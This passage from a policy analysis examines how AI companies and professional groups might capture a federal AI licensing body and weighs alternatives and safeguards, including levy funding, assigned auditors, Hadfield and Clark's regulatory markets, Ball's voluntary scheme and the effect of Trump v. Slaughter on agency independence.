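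Ball also warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and many other professionals whose income AI threatens could lobby a central regulator to slow AI down, a danger that drug regulation mostly lacks. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. These groups are not the industry the agency regulates, so their success would not be regulatory capture in the usual sense, but it could harm the public in the same way as an entry barrier.

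These differences make capture that weakens the rules a greater threat to an AI licensing body than to the FDA. The case for expecting capture that raises barriers to entry is less clear and depends more on how Congress writes the law.

### Whether the alternatives would be safer

Lawsuits are the hardest of the alternatives to capture. Different judges and juries decide different cases, and the general rules on negligence apply to every industry, so an AI company has no single agency to win over and cannot easily get a special rule from a court. Dickinson sees this generality as the great strength of existing law. But companies can still lobby legislators. According to Ball, many states have capped certain damages or given companies a defence if their products met federal standards. Ball thinks these reforms made the system more predictable, but they are also the kind of change an industry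 would lobby for.

Liability is worse at preventing harm. A court acts after someone has been hurt, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. Ball reports that most injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely establish the facts in public. Roughly half the compensation goes to lawyers and other costs, compared with about 15 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Victims also tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault.

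Disclosure laws, which require companies to publish what they know about their models' risks, give companies less to gain from capture because no official decides whether a model may be released. Companies would instead try to influence what they must disclose, for example by seeking broad exemptions for trade secrets. The redactions in METR's assessment show how hard it would be for an outsider to challenge a trade-secret claim. The R Street Institute doubts that transparency rules have much effect on consumers, but journalists, researchers and rival companies might still use the information. A captured licensing body might certify a dangerous model as safe, in addition to leaving the public poorly informed as a captured disclosure law would.

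Private auditors would be easier to influence if companies could choose them. Ball's proposal would allow that choice but tries to prevent the influence. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each developer could choose to join one, which would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a body negligently overlooked violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their immunity. A careful developer would therefore have reason to avoid an auditor known to be lax.

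The threat of revocation might be less convincing in practice. Suppose one auditor covered four of the five largest developers and missed a serious violation at one of them. Revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once, so the commission would be under great pressure to find another solution. Until such a failure, the auditor would have a commercial reason to be cheap and undemanding. Ball acknowledges that the auditors would need to recruit from the AI industry and that this could compromise their independence. The proposal still involves a government licence, for the auditor instead of the model, so companies that wanted weak rules would have a reason to try to capture the commission.

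Congress could also leave the matter to the White House, which began voluntary reviews of frontier models in June 2026. Londoño opposes licensing but thinks this arrangement may be worse. When Anthropic widened access to Fable and Mythos, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not find a practical way to comply and shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later, after private negotiations and with new restrictions. According to Londoño, there was no public standard for what had made it too dangerous or what would make it safe. A formal agency would normally have to give reasons and allow an appeal. Industry did not benefit from the shutdown, but secret negotiations could just as easily favour a company that the White House liked.

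Governments can also combine these options, though the argument against licensing treats them as rivals. Drug companies need the FDA's approval and can still face lawsuits over harm from their products. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval regulation coexists with other forms of control in many industries, though with some friction. An AI licence could operate alongside liability and public disclosure, so a company that captured the agency would still have to worry about courts and the press.

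### How likely capture would have to be

Even if companies would probably capture an AI agency, it would not follow that the public was better off without one. Let B be the benefit to the public of an agency that nobody has captured, b the benefit of a captured one, and A the benefit of the best alternative, after allowing for the chance that companies would capture that too. If p is the probability that companies capture the licensing agency, then licensing is the better choice when

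(1 − p)B + pb > A.

Suppose licensing by an uncaptured agency has a value (B) of 100 and the alternative to licensing has a value (A) of 40. If a captured agency would still do some good, with b at 20, licensing is better as long as the probability of capture is below 75 percent. If a captured agency would do serious harm, with b at −50, the limit falls to 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the severity of capture matters as well as its likelihood.

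The FDA's record is most informative about b. It suggests that an agency can make some decisions that favour industry and still force companies to produce evidence that protects the public. It gives no reliable estimate of p for AI, because researchers have rarely been able to prove capture even at the FDA, and because the industries differ. It is least informative about B, since an AI agency would have much less reliable tests. If those tests could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, a licence would do little good even without industry influence.

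## Designing an AI licensing body that resists capture

Congress could design an AI licensing body to be harder for companies to capture, and to still do some good if they captured it. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually higher spending, slower decisions or less expertise. Some also reduce the industry's influence only by giving politicians more.

### Funding that no developer controls

An agency that depends on fees has reason to keep the companies that pay them content, especially if there are only a few. Suppose an AI licensing body costs $400 million a year, and five developers each file four applications a year at $20 million apiece:

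5 × 4 × $20 million = $400 million.

If one developer withdraws, the agency loses $80 million, a fifth of its budget. It could make up the loss by raising the fee to $25 million, but each remaining developer would then supply a quarter of its income. A developer might withdraw because it had merged with a rival, moved its releases abroad or decided to keep its best models for its own use. The agency's managers could work out for themselves how much income they might lose by an unpopular refusal, so a developer would not have to threaten them.

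No drug company has comparable leverage over the FDA. The fee for a full application, about $4.6 million, is roughly a third of 1 percent of the fee money the FDA spent on drug review in 2025. If one company stops applying, the agency can spread the cost over hundreds of others.

Congress could instead charge AI developers a levy, perhaps a fixed share of what they spend on computing power, and pay it into general government funds. It would then appropriate $400 million for the agency separately. The table assumes the levy also raises $80 million from each developer.

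| Event | If the agency keeps its fees | If developers pay a levy into general funds |
|---|---|---|
| One developer withdraws | The agency loses $80 million | The Treasury loses $80 million and the agency loses nothing |
| Each developer files three applications instead of four | The agency loses $100 million | The agency loses nothing |
| Congress cuts tax funding for regulators by a quarter | The agency loses nothing, if it can spend fees without an annual vote | The agency loses $100 million |

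A levy would therefore make the agency more dependent on Congress. But fees have not protected the FDA from politics either. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that the administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in July 2025, although industry pays for nearly half of the agency's budget. Congress could also fund the agency permanently, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, but a year later Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw by almost half.

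The FDA's record gives only moderate support for abandoning fees, because most of the evidence of harm concerns review deadlines. It may be more useful to end the negotiations over fees than to end the fees themselves. If Congress set the fee by formula, AI developers would have no regular occasion to bargain for shorter reviews.

### Pay, cooling-off periods and advisers

Higher pay would make a later job in industry less tempting. Under Kalmenovitz and colleagues' formula, officials who could earn ten times as much at an AI company might give up 40 percent of their potential pay to avoid a one-year lobbying ban. If the government tripled their pay, the AI company would pay about 3.3 times as much, and they might give up about 13 percent. An extra $400,000 a year for each of 200 technical staff would cost $80 million, as much as the agency in the example would lose if a developer withdrew.

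A cooling-off period limits former officials' use of personal connections by barring them from dealing with their old agency. An AI agency could apply the ban to everyone who reviews models, whatever their salary, and extend it to advising a new employer behind the scenes. The evidence that longer bans reduce leniency is weak, and the estimated effect is small. The ban could be a serious burden on recruits, because a year away from frontier AI would leave an expert badly out of date. Paying former staff during the ban would make it fairer but more expensive.

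The drug evidence supports excluding outside advisers who work only for the applicant. It is less clear that an AI agency should accept advisers with ties to several companies, as the FDA might. With only five developers, an adviser who owned shares in one could profit if the agency refused a rival's model. Ball suggests rules for private regulators that would also suit a public one, including making people sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off governing boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Strict limits might deprive the agency of expertise, as they seem to have done at the FDA after 2007.

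### Testers the developer does not choose

A developer that runs its own safety tests controls much of what the regulator knows. Hiring an outside auditor helps only if the auditor can report bad results without losing the developer as a client.

The best evidence on how to keep auditors independent comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected half of the factories they studied, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

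The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor. An AI agency would also find the repeat measurements harder to copy, because inspectors can check a chimney with a standard instrument, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model would try to escape human control.

Illinois has adopted part of this design. In July 2026 it became the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the audits begin in 2028 and that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still hires the auditor, and has to publish only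 a high-level summary of the report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

California enacted a law on AI auditors, SB 813, on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The state will designate organisations with "demonstrated expertise" to assess AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. A companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Screening should keep out incompetent auditors, but it does less to stop a competent auditor from going easy on a client in order to be hired again.

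A licensing body could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from the levy, or by running the tests with its own staff. Government testers would have no client to lose, but they would need expensive computing power and full access to unreleased models, which developers would worry might leak. The agency would also have to hire more of the experts whose salaries it could least afford. Assigned auditors would be cheaper to start with, because groups that test AI models already exist.

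### Checks after release and a public record

Officials who approved a model would have reason to play down later signs that it was dangerous. David Graham made a similar complaint about the FDA after Vioxx was withdrawn. To guard against this, Congress could give a separate office its own budget, direct access to incident reports and the power to suspend a licence.

The National Transportation Safety Board is a partial precedent. It investigates air crashes separately from the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions without criticising its own, but it can only recommend changes. An AI office that could suspend licences would be stronger, but it would compete with the licensing staff for experts, and the two offices might make contradictory demands of developers. Separation would achieve little if both offices answered to a politician who wanted the same result from both, as happened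 with the agencies that regulated offshore drilling.

An AI licensing body would help outsiders detect undue influence by publishing its reasons for each decision, staff dissents and a log of its meetings with developers. The FDA's published reviews let outsiders see the dispute over eteplirsen, but the agency kept such poor records of its contacts with Biogen over Aduhelm that their full extent was hidden. Publicity alone is a weak deterrent, since criticism over eteplirsen in 2016 did not stop the FDA from overruling its advisers on Aduhelm in 2021.

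Some details of AI tests would help criminals or competitors, so the agency could not publish everything. It could give the complete file to the Government Accountability Office, which could then report whether the redactions concealed anything important. Officials might also write less candidly if they expected publication, particularly if they feared for their jobs, and that fear could keep them from using a right to publish dissents. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar 2026) cites a recent survey in which only 22.5 percent of federal employees were confident they could report suspected lawbreaking without retaliation, down from 72 percent in 2024.

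### An advocate for the public

Developers can afford to send lawyers and scientists to every meeting about a licence, while most of the people a bad decision might harm do not know the meeting is happening. Congress could fund an advocate to represent those people. The advocate would see the confidential file, question the developer's evidence and ask a court to review decisions the agency had not justified.

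Many American states already pay for an office that represents households when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. These offices argue mainly about costs and profits, which accountants can check, but an AI advocate would have to argue about uncertain risks and would need its own technical staff. Giving the office $20 million a year would add 5 percent to the hypothetical budget. Lawsuits would also delay some good models, and an advocate who won attention by opposing releases might oppose too many.

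The right to sue is the hardest part to secure. Federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show that they have suffered or will suffer an injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it could not show that the rules injured them. A private group suing on behalf of the public could fail for the same reason. If the advocate were a federal official instead, the president could probably fire them for suing the administration, and judges might hesitate to settle a dispute within the executive branch.

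Congress could reduce this problem by making the agency answer the advocate's objections in writing before deciding. A person or company injured by the decision could then cite a poor answer in court. This would work less well for catastrophic risks, because a court might find the danger too speculative until the harm occurred.

### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

A company that captures a single national regulator has captured all of the regulation. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose dividing the work among competing private regulators that the government licenses. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019. It works as follows:

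1. The government sets the result it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or as a general principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or charities, after they show that their methods can achieve that result.
3. Every company the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
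4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the outcomes, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence would guarantee a minimum level of safety. Hadfield and Clark mainly want to attract investment into new methods of regulation, such as software that continuously checks a bank's AI system. They think government agencies are poorly suited to inventing such tools, even with good engineers.

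Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to the danger of someone using a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license firms whose testing gave "high confidence" that the model would not help terrorists and other non-state groups produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and revise the test as they learned more.

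A government can compare regulators by counting car accidents, but it cannot count the biological attacks that a good red-teaming firm has prevented, so it would have to judge the firm's methods. That would require much of the technical knowledge that a direct licensing body would need. Hadfield and Clark accept that their system would reduce the government's need for in-house experts but not remove it.

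The most obvious objection to private regulators is that developers would choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They reply that the government would check results and could take away a regulator's licence, and that regulators would have a commercial reason to expose rivals that cut corners. They add that officials could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than, say, 1,000 AI companies.

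That last reply does not help much with frontier AI. If there are only five leading developers, supervising five regulators is no easier than supervising the developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that an industry of two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Caps on market share and rules that make switching easier might help a little, but they would not create more customers for the regulators.

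Hadfield and Clark also discuss two failures of private oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA lacked the money to supervise Boeing properly. They conclude that private regulation works only if the government is willing to pay for oversight and use its powers. A government under the industry's influence might be unwilling to do either.

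### Ball's voluntary version

Ball drew on Hadfield and Clark's idea but would make joining voluntary. Developers that joined a licensed private body would in return be immune from most lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but not from lawsuits over harm from their own use of them.

If a developer broke the standards, the private body could withdraw the developer's certificate and the immunity that came with it. The government commission that licensed the private bodies would periodically audit them and decide whether to renew their licences. Its members would include the heads of relevant federal agencies and people from outside government appointed by Congress and the president. Ball would not give the commission broad rulemaking power, in order to prevent political interference and keep it from taking on unrelated causes.

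To deter shopping for lenient auditors, Ball proposes that all of a negligent auditor's clients lose their immunity. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument", meant only for serious misconduct.

The strength of this deterrent depends on how likely the commission is to act. Suppose a lenient auditor saves a developer $5 million a year, and losing immunity would cost the developer $250 million. The lenient auditor is then cheaper unless the chance of losing immunity is above 2 percent a year. That chance could easily be lower if disasters are rare or the commission is reluctant to act. Smaller penalties, such as fines for the auditor or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose.

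Ball would also consider a narrower immunity that ended once the damage passed a limit, such as $500 million. Developers could then still be sued over the worst disasters, whichever auditor they chose. But the narrower immunity would be less attractive, and because the scheme is voluntary, some developers might stay out.

A commission that assigned auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would more directly prevent companies from shopping for auditors. But it would also end the competition for customers that Ball, and Hadfield and Clark, expect to produce better and cheaper methods. Frontier AI has so few customers that this competition would be weak anyway, so assigning auditors seems the better choice.

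Another way to prevent shopping is to have only one private regulator. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that the idea of a national AI regulator was flawed. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under that supervision. A single industry-run body with no public agency above it would be the easiest of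 these designs to capture.

### Protecting officials from the president

Each of these designs needs public officials who can refuse a powerful company, even one with allies in the White House. For decades Congress tried to protect the heads of some agencies by giving them fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

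Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be free to remove those who exercise it. The FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court overruled whatever remained of a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

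An AI licensing body would almost certainly fall under the same rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", as an AI agency would when it refused a licence. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its historical link to the early national banks, but an AI agency has no similar history. Ballotpedia reports that on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left in place an order that stopped Trump from removing a Federal Reserve governor while her case continued.

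The table sets out what Congress could still use to protect an AI licensing body.

| Protection | Position after the 2026 rulings |
|---|---|
| Removal of agency heads only for cause | Almost certainly unavailable |
| Fixed terms for agency heads | Lawful, but the president could dismiss them before the term ended |
| Job protection for reviewers and other career staff | Unsettled |
| Senate approval of appointments | Available |
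| Minimum attendance and large majorities for votes | Probably available |
| Duties to consult, give reasons and publish | Available |

The law on the Federal Communications Commission does not expressly limit the removal of commissioners, but earlier presidents assumed that a fixed term gave them some protection, according to Tech Policy Press. After the ruling, that assumption would be unsafe.

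Job protection for career staff may matter more, since they would test the models and write the reviews. Bednar thinks the ruling is best read as applying only to agency heads, because the Court did not overrule older decisions that allow Congress to protect lower officials. But the Court wrote broadly that "subordinates who exercise the President's power" are subject to removal, and Bednar expects the administration to rely on that language. Just Security notes that the administration has already removed job protection from some civil servants through new regulations.

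In *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, published in Notice & Comment, the law professor Zachary Price argues for protecting reviewers from dismissal at will. The president still controls policy if agency heads can overrule the reviewers. Overruling a reviewer openly is also politically damaging in a way that quietly replacing one would not be. An AI agency could adopt this arrangement and publish every case in which its leaders overruled the staff.

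Price also doubts that the loss of legal protection will matter as much as it seems to. A 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis found little correlation between an agency's legal protections and its reputation for independence. The Federal Reserve has both, and politicians of both parties have defended it. When prosecutors investigated its building costs, a Republican senator held up all appointments to its board until the government dropped the investigation. A new AI agency would have to earn such a reputation while making its most controversial decisions.

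Voting rules would give the Senate or the minority party some power over the agency, but they could also paralyse it. Suppose a commission of five needs three members to act and the president dismisses three. No new model could be released if developers need the agency's permission first, but every release would go ahead if the agency has to act to block it. Under the second rule, a company that wanted weak regulation might lobby the president to dismiss commissioners. When Congress chooses between these rules, it would need to consider what happens if the commission has too few members to act.

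The measures that most reduce developers' influence tend to increase the government's. Tax funding gives Congress more control, and government testers work for officials whom the president can dismiss. Removing advisers with industry ties creates vacancies for political allies, as the dismissals from the CDC's vaccine committee showed. Private auditors are less exposed to pressure from the president but more exposed to pressure from the companies that pay them. Having officials assign the auditors and pay them through a levy would be a reasonable compromise, provided the officials had to make assignments by a published or random procedure.

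State regulators could provide another check, because a developer would have to win over several governments instead of one. The Court's ruling concerns the president's powers, so a state could still protect its AI commissioners from dismissal by the governor if its constitution allowed. But the cost of satisfying different rules would give even a careful developer a reason to ask Congress to override state law.
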